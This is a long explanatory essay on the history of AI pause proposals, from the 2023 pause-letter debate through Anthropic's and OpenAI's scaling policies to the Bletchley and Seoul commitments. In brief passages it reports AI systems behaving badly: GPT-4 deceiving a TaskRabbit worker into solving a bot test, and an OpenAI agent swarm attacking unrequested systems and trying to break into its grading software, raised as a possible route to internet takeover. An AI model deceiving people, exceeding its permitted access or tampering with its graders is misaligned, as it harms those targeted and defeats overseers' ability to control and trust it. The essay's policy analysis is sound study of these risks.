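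His point about products built on GPT-4 is harder to answer. Developers were starting to connect existing models to the internet through plugins, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Kahn's readers that mistakes by such systems could cause real financial or physical harm. A limit on new training runs doesn't address that risk. This is a good reason for further rules alongside a pause, but it doesn't show that the pause itself was a mistake.

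### Whether the models were dangerous

LeCun and Ng thought the Institute was worrying far too early. LeCun argued that models like GPT-4 had a very superficial understanding of the world, and that trying to make human-level AI safe before having some blueprint for it was like designing seatbelts for a car that did not exist. Ng guessed that human-level AI might be 30 to 50 years away, and could not see how a six-month pause would help with something so distant. He also rejected the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, because a virus could plausibly escape from a laboratory and he saw no realistic risk that an AI system would.

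The Institute answered with examples of harm from existing systems. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could generate new biochemical weapons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks, reported that GPT-4 could, with suitable prompting, trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. These cases show that misuse and deception were already possible, but they fall short of the loss of human control that the letter warned about. Tegmark relied more on forecasts, saying that company leaders and researchers had shortened their estimates of the time to human-level AI from decades to as little as one or two years.

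Events have supported Tegmark's view of where AI was heading. Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded them. Ng had thought it implausible that AI would escape human control for decades, perhaps centuries. The incident came only three years later, though it did little damage and was far from a takeover.

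LeCun and Ng had a stronger case about the six months the pause would have covered, since no system that developers trained in that time caused a catastrophe. But nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, and the Institute wanted developers to show that a system was safe before building it.

LeCun's distinction between research and products also helps his case less than he supposed. He told Ng that OpenAI had stopped doing open research and was now developing products, which he thought governments might sometimes have reason to regulate. OpenAI's next training run would have been part of that product development, so his defence of scientific freedom did not obviously apply to the main company the Institute wanted to stop.

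### What to do with the time

Altman told the Senate he did not know what developers would do after six months. Ng thought more safety research, auditing and public funding would all be more constructive than a pause.

The Institute had said its "central hope" was that competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, while governments began work on regulators, liability and the tracking of computing power. Most of Ng's constructive alternatives were among these proposals. But the Institute conceded that its wider programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

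In the six months after the letter, without a pause, the EU strengthened its draft AI law and Congress held hearings. But Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complained in September that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to openness about its training data. Developers might have agreed on more if they had stopped competing for half a year, but it is hard to believe that they and several governments would have finished everything on the letter's list.

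Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. The letter had put the pause before the rules, but by then Tegmark wanted the rules to come first. He wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. AI developers that could not yet meet the agency's standards would have to wait, so the standards would "cause there to be a pause". This September proposal was closer to the tests and safety standards that Altman had told the Senate he preferred, except that Tegmark wanted a government to enforce them.

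### Amodei's verdict in 2026

Amodei discussed pausing again in a September 2026 essay that urged companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting training. He wrote that pausing "made little sense back then" because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control more advanced systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought, models had become an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong.

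Amodei agrees with the Institute that slowing down can be right, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. But he denies that 2023 was the time to do it, and so rejects the Institute's claim that the point at which developers should limit themselves "is now". His reasons do not depend on China or on the difficulty of enforcement, the objections that Gates and Pichai pressed hardest.

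He is persuasive about laboratory research, because many of the failures that researchers now study did not exist in GPT-4. But the Institute wanted to use the pause for more than experiments on models. A government does not need a powerful model to set up a regulator, train inspectors or register large computing centres. Aguirre complained in September 2023 that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now", and three years later Amodei was still asking for government help so that companies could coordinate.

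Amodei also gave this verdict late, and he is an interested party because Anthropic was among the companies the Institute asked to stop. Anthropic's spokesperson did not give this reason in 2023. It may well have been Amodei's reason at the time, but the public record doesn't show that.

If Amodei is right, the best time to slow down is when models are capable enough that researchers can learn something from them but still too weak to do catastrophic harm. That period could be short. In the same essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

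## The first company policies with stop conditions and the Bletchley summit, 2023

In September 2023, the week the pause letter's six months ran out, Anthropic became the first leading developer to publish a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The British government then advised developers to prepare for a pause, and OpenAI made a promise similar to Anthropic's in December. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

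### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, none of which was a promise to stop. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text.

The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or an ability to copy themselves. They would share what they learned about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish each major model's abilities and limits. They would also study harms such as discrimination and support AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

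The commitment to test models came closest to a stop condition, but the companies did not say what they would do about a bad result. A developer could have found that its new model was useful to bioterrorists, published a vague account of the finding and released the model without breaking the commitments. The White House stated in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them. But it set no standard of safety, and nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

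Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model released by then. These were nearly the same models that the Future of Life Institute had asked developers not to train. The White House accepted that companies would train them and asked for the resulting models to be tested. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

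### Anthropic's promise to pause

ARC Evals, now called METR, worked with the researcher Paul Christiano on a general proposal for how developers should act on test results, and published it a week after Anthropic's policy. Under the proposal, a developer should name the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, state which protections it relies on, and test often enough to get early warning. It should be ready to pause if dangerous capabilities arrive before adequate protections, and it should let outsiders check that it is keeping these commitments. Some dangers, such as a model able to cause human extinction, might call for an indefinite pause, because the protections would depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule.

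Anthropic (2023) put the idea into practice in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. The policy dealt with catastrophes directly caused by a model, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels US laboratories use for dangerous germs.

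| Level | What the model can do | Needed to keep the weights | Needed before anyone uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly cause a catastrophe; for example, a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Gives some dangerous information, but too unreliably to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers, and tests for signs of ASL-3 | Rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests, a published description of the model |
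| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive | Security that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to defeat, and that states could defeat only at significant expense | World-class experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail; automatic detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this before training an ASL-3 model | As yet undefined | As yet undefined |

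Anthropic classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2 and saw a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3. It measured the added danger against search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' models from that baseline because otherwise one reckless release would have lowered the standard for everyone.

Anthropic wanted to stop before a model became dangerous, so it had to test during training. It promised to test every time "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. Anthropic also aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would reach the next level.

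Suppose the danger begins at 60 units, so the alarm goes off at 10. In the worst case, a model passes a test at 9.9 units and Anthropic next tests it at about 40, which sets off the alarm with 20 units to spare. This works only if Anthropic has correctly judged where the danger begins, and the company admitted that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

A model would trigger the alarm for the ability to survive and copy itself if it passed half of a list of tasks. In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), someone who had helped draft the method added that a 10 percent success rate was enough to count a task as passed. Testers were also supposed to spend about $1,000 on computation for each task, so that they did not miss an ability by spending too little.

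If an alarm sounded, Anthropic would do the following:

1. If it already had the next level's security in place, it would activate it and continue training.
2. If it did not, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one, update the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, it would stay paused until it had defined that level and put the security in place.
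5. If the model had already passed the next level, it would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

The third step is the weak point, because Anthropic's own staff would decide whether the alarm was false while training of an expensive model was paused partway through. Anthropic somewhat limited the temptation to dismiss the alarm by requiring its board to approve changes to the policy and by promising to publish them before they took effect. But it reserved the right to loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe.

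Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, though it gave no figures. During a pause, customers would keep the models they already had. In its announcement, Anthropic compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before sale. It hoped that if all the leading developers adopted such policies, they would compete to solve safety problems, because solving them would be the only way to keep scaling.

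### What Britain asked of developers

In September, ahead of the Bletchley summit, British technology secretary Donelan asked leading developers for their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). The government's list of company policies also includes one from Inflection.

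On the same day, the government published its own suggestions in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It covered nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". It suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance, specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Developers should also commit to mitigations for each threshold and prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the mitigations were in place. Preparation could include warning customers that they might lose access and planning how to limit the disruption.

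The government also suggested that developers tell the authorities about a large training run before starting it, and justify the risk. This proposal was closer to the pause letter's burden of proof than Anthropic's policy was, since Anthropic could start training without persuading anyone outside the company.

In April a British minister was "not sure" about a pause. Six months later the government was advising companies to prepare for one, but it described its suggestions as a "potential menu" for companies to choose from and stressed that they were not government policy.

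Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023) compared the first six companies' answers with the government's 42 suggested practices. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a practice it possibly met and none for a practice it failed to meet. Anthropic scored 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

These totals are a poor measure of willingness to stop, because preparing to pause was one practice among 42 and a company that ignored it lost at most 2 of 84 points. The reviewers' comments are more useful. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Its answer, *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. DeepMind was still preparing its approach, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's, which was unfinished. OpenAI had not yet made clear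 whether it would set thresholds or prepare to pause.

### Pausing at the Bletchley summit

Ministers, developers and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The British government published the chairs' notes from the first day's discussions as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and one of the eight sets mentions a pause.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the discussion of losing control over AI. According to the notes of the discussion, her group thought that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule it out for future ones. The group said it "may be suitable" to restrict some aspects of frontier development further, or "potentially even" to pause them while safety research continued. It added that this would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting around the restrictions.

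Donelan chaired the discussion of company scaling policies. Participants disagreed about how far developers should scale and whether scaling was inevitable. They agreed that companies needed to improve their policies within months and that governments would still have to regulate. Donelan's summary does not mention pausing, although her department had just recommended preparing for it. Teo's group named no condition that would trigger a pause.

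The notes did not commit anyone to anything, because they don't attribute views to particular countries or companies and the government published them only as the summit's chair. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the summit, did not call for a pause.

### A route to a pause or a substitute for one

That autumn, people who agreed that AI could be catastrophic argued about whether policies like Anthropic's would make a pause more likely. Holden Karnofsky wanted a far broader pause than the letter's. In *We're not ready*, published five days before the summit, he described a global, legally enforced halt that would also cover work on better algorithms and the production of advanced AI chips. It could last for decades, with occasional small steps forward.

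He did not campaign for this, because he expected too few people to agree and feared that the result would be a partial ban. Researchers might move to countries without a ban, or careful developers might obey a badly enforced rule that careless ones ignored. He still thought that a US law against training runs larger than the current frontier would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought that a spottily enforced executive order that the next administration would probably cancel would be bad.

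Karnofsky thought that conditional policies could attract people who considered the danger remote, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who cared most about staying ahead of other countries. Once they all accepted that something could justify a pause, they could debate what would justify it. He thought the most valuable step was agreeing that anyone needed to prepare for a pause at all.

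One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause, and that the idea seemed extreme mainly to industry insiders. Another doubted that this support would survive a hardware ban that effectively dismantled companies like Nvidia.

Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This is a reason to be cautious about his preference for company policies, though his views were not convenient for either company. He also believed that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, which contradicts Dario Amodei's later view that a pause then made little sense.

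Evan Hubinger was more critical of the pause campaign. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he complained that it lacked a coherent policy, even though a concrete one was available whose success might depend on public support.

Christiano thought that even early policies like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if safeguards lagged. He estimated that very good policies could cut the risk of catastrophe by perhaps a factor of ten. He explained in the comments that this estimate assumed international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part, rather than voluntary promises. He expected clear signs of danger to appear before a catastrophe and thought a pause would be much easier to get once they had. He argued that such regulation would need less political will than an immediate global moratorium, but conceded that this was debatable.

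A critic in the same discussion called the tenfold estimate "wild". The critic argued that even nearly perfect tests might lead to a pause of only a few years, when making advanced AI safe could take much longer. Meanwhile, people could keep improving models whose weights were already public. Christiano replied that a good policy would keep the pause in place until the problem was solved. But he admitted he did not know whether such a pause was feasible even with strong evidence of danger, and he thought most of the risk came from failing to deal with dangers people could already see.

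That admission matters for a promise by a single company, because competitive pressure would also affect the company's judgement of when it was safe to resume.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute denied that anyone could scale frontier AI responsibly. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023), he still welcomed it as a first step when companies named conditions for a pause. He objected to where they put the burden of proof, and wanted developers to promise not to proceed unless they had a pressing need to.

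Soares also asked what would happen if the leading developers all found they could not proceed safely while smaller groups were close behind. No company can solve this by pausing, so governments would need their own plan.

Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI criticized the design of the policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argued that in other dangerous industries, a company decides how much risk is tolerable and then shows that its risk is below that level. Anthropic had described worrying capabilities without stating what probability of disaster it would accept. Campos also feared that such policies would lead policymakers to underestimate the dangers.

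The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later proposed numerical thresholds in *Responsible Scaling*. For example, if a company set its ASL-4 threshold at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, it would set its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million. This would address Campos's criticism in principle, but nobody had a reliable way to estimate such small probabilities for a new kind of model.

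The two sides were closer than they sounded, since Karnofsky, Christiano and ARC Evals all thought regulation was necessary, and Soares preferred stop conditions to none. They disagreed mainly about how politicians would respond to company standards. Karnofsky expected the standards to become the minimum for later laws, while critics worried that governments would treat them as enough. Britain's suggestions gave both views some support. Within weeks of Anthropic's policy, the government had adopted the idea of preparing to pause, but had made it optional.

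### OpenAI's version and Karnofsky's primer

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Staff would rate each model before and after mitigations, and repeat the tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

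The rating after mitigations determined what OpenAI could do with a model. It could release a model rated medium or below. It could keep developing a model rated high but not release it. If a model was rated critical, OpenAI had to stop making it more capable, although safety work could continue.

Under these limits, OpenAI could have kept improving a model that helped biology students make biological weapons, provided it kept the model secure and unreleased. A model reached high risk if it gave meaningful help with such a weapon to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course, and critical risk if it gave that help to anyone at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the policy but thought it vague in places and its critical thresholds too high.

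OpenAI's chief executive would make the decisions by default. An internal safety group would advise him but could not block him. The board could overrule him. OpenAI said a pause might be necessary, but only as a "last resort".

It also described two hypothetical cases. In one, staff forecast that a model would reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stopped training until it had mitigations that would reduce the risk to high. In the other, OpenAI held back a highly persuasive model until mitigations made it fit for release. The mitigations worked in both cases, and OpenAI gave no example of what it would do if they failed.

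Karnofsky presented conditional commitments to a wider policy audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, his primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It came out in September 2024, four months after the Seoul commitments, so it could explain the signatories' promise but could not have inspired it. His example of a threshold specified the novice weapon-maker's budget and deadline, which made it more precise than Anthropic's "substantially increase the risk". This partly answered Campos's objection, though the threshold still measured a model's capabilities rather than the likelihood of a disaster.

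In October 2023 Karnofsky had recommended company policies as a way to build agreement on "conditional pausing", but in the primer he put safeguards first and treated delay as the fallback. Anthropic's policy had the same logic, but the change in emphasis meant that a minister or an executive could endorse that approach without asking anyone for a pause.

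## The Seoul commitments of May 2024

In May 2024 sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below a threshold. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Cohere, none of which had agreed to the pause. The promise was a small step for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had detailed policies on such risks (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2024). The other thirteen promised to publish such policies before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

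### The hosts and the signatories

Britain and South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May as a successor to the Bletchley summit. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a "mini summit". On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online meeting of leaders and selected companies. On the second, the two countries' technology ministers chaired a meeting in Seoul.

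The hosts obtained the companies' agreement, announced it and kept the official list of signatories, but they did not sign the commitments or take on any duty to enforce them. They also had little right to be consulted, because the companies agreed to seek advice from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. Two signatories are headquartered in South Korea and none in Britain, unless one counts DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, as a separate company.

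| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

MLex (2025) reported that the British government added the last four names on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit. Nvidia mainly designs the chips that other companies use to train their models, while Magic, a Californian start-up, is trying to build human-level AI by automating programming. Elon Musk's xAI had signed at the start, so Musk had backed both the pause letter and, through his company, the conditional promise.

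The commitments cover only frontier AI, a term the companies limited to systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a company whose best model is less capable than those has promised nothing about that model, however dangerous it may be.

### The eight clauses

The companies first repeated, in substance, the eight White House commitments of July 2023. They then made new promises in eight numbered clauses, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published in full. The first four clauses contain the stop condition and everything it depends on.

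In Clause I, the companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". That qualification matters for a promise not to develop a model. If Alder, the hypothetical developer that signed the commitments, decides that tests during its next training run would not be appropriate and examines the model only when it is finished, it can still refuse to sell a dangerous model but will already have developed it.

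Assessments should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Companies should also consider results from their home governments and outside testers, again "as appropriate".

Clause II requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A very capable model can therefore stay within the thresholds if its safeguards are good enough. The company must monitor how close its models are to a breach, explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should get advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and its thresholds should be consistent with international agreements that government has joined.

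The companies did not specify what a threshold should measure. It could depend on a capability, as in Anthropic's policy, on an estimate of risk, as Siméon Campos had wanted, or on safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. They said that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but not who should be able to assess this. They did not adopt the British government's stricter suggestion of October 2023, that several observers should be able to agree on whether one had been.

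Clause III says companies must explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds. Its two examples are changing how a system behaves and securing the weights of unreleased models.

Clause IV covers when companies will stop developing or deploying a model. Ordinarily, they will have processes for developing and deploying it further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. "In the extreme", they promise that they will not develop or deploy the model at all if mitigations "cannot be applied" to bring its risks under the thresholds.

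The companies made the extreme promise directly but listed the ordinary rule among the "processes they intend to follow", so their firmest wording applies to the case least likely to arise. The word "cannot" narrows that case further, since a company that expects to find a safeguard next year can argue that it has not reached the extreme. The ordinary rule should still prevent that company from developing the model further in the meantime, if it follows its own process.

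The clause also leaves practical questions open. The companies did not define "deploy", so it is unclear whether a company that withholds a model from customers may let its own staff use it. They did not agree on what to do with the weights of a model that is found to be too dangerous after training. The text also does not mention rivals, so unlike METR's 2023 proposal, it contains no exception for a company that continues because a competitor is continuing.

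In clauses V to VIII, the companies promised to keep investing in better tests and safeguards, and to assign people and resources to the work. They also promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give more detail to trusted actors such as home governments, "as appropriate". Finally, they promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their models and check that they are following their frameworks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

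### Who judges a breach, and what follows

Outsiders can advise a signatory on its thresholds, test results and mitigations, but they cannot overrule it. A company that dislikes a result can also change its approach, as long as it publishes its reasons.

The commitments require a company to mitigate the risk or stop when its model breaches a threshold, but they set no consequence for a company that breaks them. The companies accepted no fines, inspections or complaints procedure, and they did not agree on a way to remove a signatory from the list.

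The British government's later conduct fits this reading. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked what ministers were doing to make sure that signatories honoured their promises. The technology minister Feryal Clark replied in writing that the government expected them all "to stand by their agreements", and that its AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers. A second question asked for an assessment of Google's compliance over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Clark's answer, published in UK Parliament's *Google* (2025), began with the same sentence about standing by agreements.

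### What the governments promised

Governments made separate promises at Seoul, and none promised to stop anything. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces the official texts.

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. They recognised that frontier developers have a "particular responsibility" and, in that connection, wrote that they "note" the companies' commitments. Diplomats use this verb to acknowledge a document without endorsing it. In the next paragraph the leaders used a warmer verb, "welcome", for a plan for their AI safety institutes to cooperate.

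On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The signatories included the United States, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the two hosts. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They hoped to have proposals ready "for consideration" before the French summit, but did not promise to have thresholds by then.

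The ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One was the ability to give non-state groups, such as terrorists, meaningful help in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission. The companies' commitments contain no comparable examples.

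| | Companies, 21 May | Ministers, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Whose threshold | Each company's own | One that countries would share |
| What it marks | Risk that is "intolerable" unless mitigated | Risk that is "severe" unless mitigated |
| Due before the French summit | A published safety framework | Proposals to discuss |
| What happens when a model reaches it | The company mitigates the risk or stops | Nothing agreed |

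The ministers also recognised that it was their role to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, but only of "commercially or publicly available" ones. That wording would not cover a model during the months a company uses it internally before release. The companies' promise was broader because it also covered development.

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies were setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would collaborate on thresholds "where risks become severe". She distinguished correctly between the two sets of thresholds but left out the companies' promise not to develop such models.

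Her junior minister, Saqib Bhatti, made the opposite mistake. In a House of Commons debate on 23 May, he suggested that the thresholds binding the sixteen companies would emerge from the French summit. Infosecurity Magazine likewise reported that risk thresholds were "to be decided in France". Both accounts made it look as if the companies had accepted a common international standard, when each had only agreed to write its own.

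### China

China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but its government did not sign either text at Seoul. According to CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it had no part in the leaders' declaration. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) that Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting. The UK government announced that China had engaged in the discussions, but did not list it as a signatory or explain why.

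In the Commons debate, Labour's Chris Bryant asked Bhatti to clarify whether China had signed the ministerial statement. Bhatti did not answer, and later said it was "really important for China to be in the room".

Zhipu.ai, a start-up that sells language models mainly to businesses, was the only Chinese company to sign in May. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Singer doubts that the others stayed away for lack of interest. MiniMax, which makes chatbots that play characters, and 01.AI, which specialises in models with public weights, joined nine months later.

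By then Chinese developers had made their own promises. On 24 December 2024, seventeen of them endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, launched by a national industry alliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives an English text. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and the cloud company of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. All three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments also signed.

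They made six promises:

- to appoint someone responsible for safety, create specialist teams and manage risk throughout a model's life
- to have experts attack and test models before each release or update
- to protect training data and users' data
- to secure the software and hardware on which models run
- to be open about what models can do, their limits and their risks
- to research the dangers of newer systems such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings

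Much of this resembles the Seoul text, and Singer thinks the drafters took direct inspiration from it. But the Chinese companies did not promise to stop in any circumstances. They undertook to "define realistic safety risk baselines", which was the closest they came to a threshold, but did not say what they would do if a model fell short of one. They gave priority to testing large models' reasoning and their reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons.

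Singer suggests that the Chinese government, worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it was embracing AI, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. This is plausible, but it is his inference, not an explanation from Chinese officials.

The Chinese promises were also voluntary, but a body close to the government followed up on them quickly. The industry alliance works with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. *AI Safety in China #19* (Concordia AI, 2025) reports that the academy asked signatories to describe, by 15 March 2025, how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. The academy cited the OpenAI and Anthropic policies in encouraging signatories to share their methods.

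Earlier work by the same alliance became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to Singer. The Chinese commitments may therefore have had a better chance of becoming law than the Seoul ones, but a law based on them would contain no stop condition unless officials added one.

In January 2025, a few weeks after signing the Chinese commitments, DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, released one of the best models in the world whose weights anyone could download. It was not among the signatories that the British government added to the Seoul commitments in February, so it had promised to test its models and manage their risks, but not to hold one back.

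### How people received the promise

Sunak called it "a world first" for so many leading companies from so many places to agree to the same commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, welcomed the companies' promise "to halt their models where they present extreme risks" until they could make them safe. He added that governments would "obviously" need other regulatory measures.

The UK government published statements from representatives of thirteen of the sixteen companies, and none mentioned stopping. OpenAI's Anna Makanju was "particularly glad" that the commitments emphasised refining approaches as the science develops, which lets a company change its plans later. Nick Clegg of Meta promoted the company's latest open model. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had thought the pause impractical, praised the growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, which had little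 to do with the severe risks that would trigger a stop.

Companies seldom use press statements to discuss the possibility of withdrawing a product, but these statements suggest that executives understood the commitments mainly as an agreement to manage risk in an orderly way. Bengio and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, focused on a different part of the document. Barnes was excited to see companies agree to set "red lines".

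People at the Future of Life Institute disagreed about the summit. Its president, Max Tegmark, accused large technology companies of using tobacco-industry tactics to distract from the dangers and delay regulation, according to the institute's newsletter. Imane Bello, who led its work on the summits, thought Seoul had been a success.

Others saw a loss of interest in safety. Semafor reported that far fewer people attended than at Bletchley. It also cited the columnist Tyler Cowen's view that the AI safety movement had peaked with the pause letter and was now "dead", although practical safety work was only beginning. CSIS named the growing number of government safety institutes and their plan to cooperate as the summit's substantive outcomes, and did not mention the companies' promise to stop.

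Critics of the promise focused on its lack of force and detail. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (University of Oxford, 2024) reports that 25 leading AI scientists warned the day before the summit that governments had made too little progress since Bletchley. After the companies signed, Sloan (2024) correctly pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* that the agreement had no legal weight, defined no specific thresholds and did not apply to competitors that had not signed. The headline's "kill switch" was misleading, because nobody had agreed to build a device for shutting models down.

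Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop told Infosecurity Magazine that the commitments were "a classic case of empty promises", and complained of vague principles such as "trustworthy" and "ethical". This criticism is less fair, because although the companies did use some such language, they had also agreed to publish thresholds with specific examples by a fixed date. In May 2024 it was too early to say whether those thresholds would be vague.

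The existing policies already gave some reason for doubt, because their thresholds were open to interpretation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), which reviews researchers' criticisms of these policies, gives the example of OpenAI's threshold for help with weapons. Reasonable observers could disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance". Policies also differed so much that outsiders could not easily compare companies. The Seoul commitments let each signatory choose its own kind of threshold, so this difficulty was likely to spread.

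Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to relying on voluntary agreements. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, they argued that companies can easily manipulate the existing tests, and that testing is "meaningless" unless a regulator can block a dangerous model. They compared AI with medicines, where the regulator decides what can be sold. They thought Britain could demand access to models and training data as a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. That might have worked for releases, but a British sales ban would not have stopped an American company from training a model and using it in the United States.

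Alec Christie, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, made the usual argument against legislation, telling ITPro that AI was developing so quickly that a law could be out of date as soon as it took effect. This is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since a law can require companies to keep their published promises without specifying what those promises must be.

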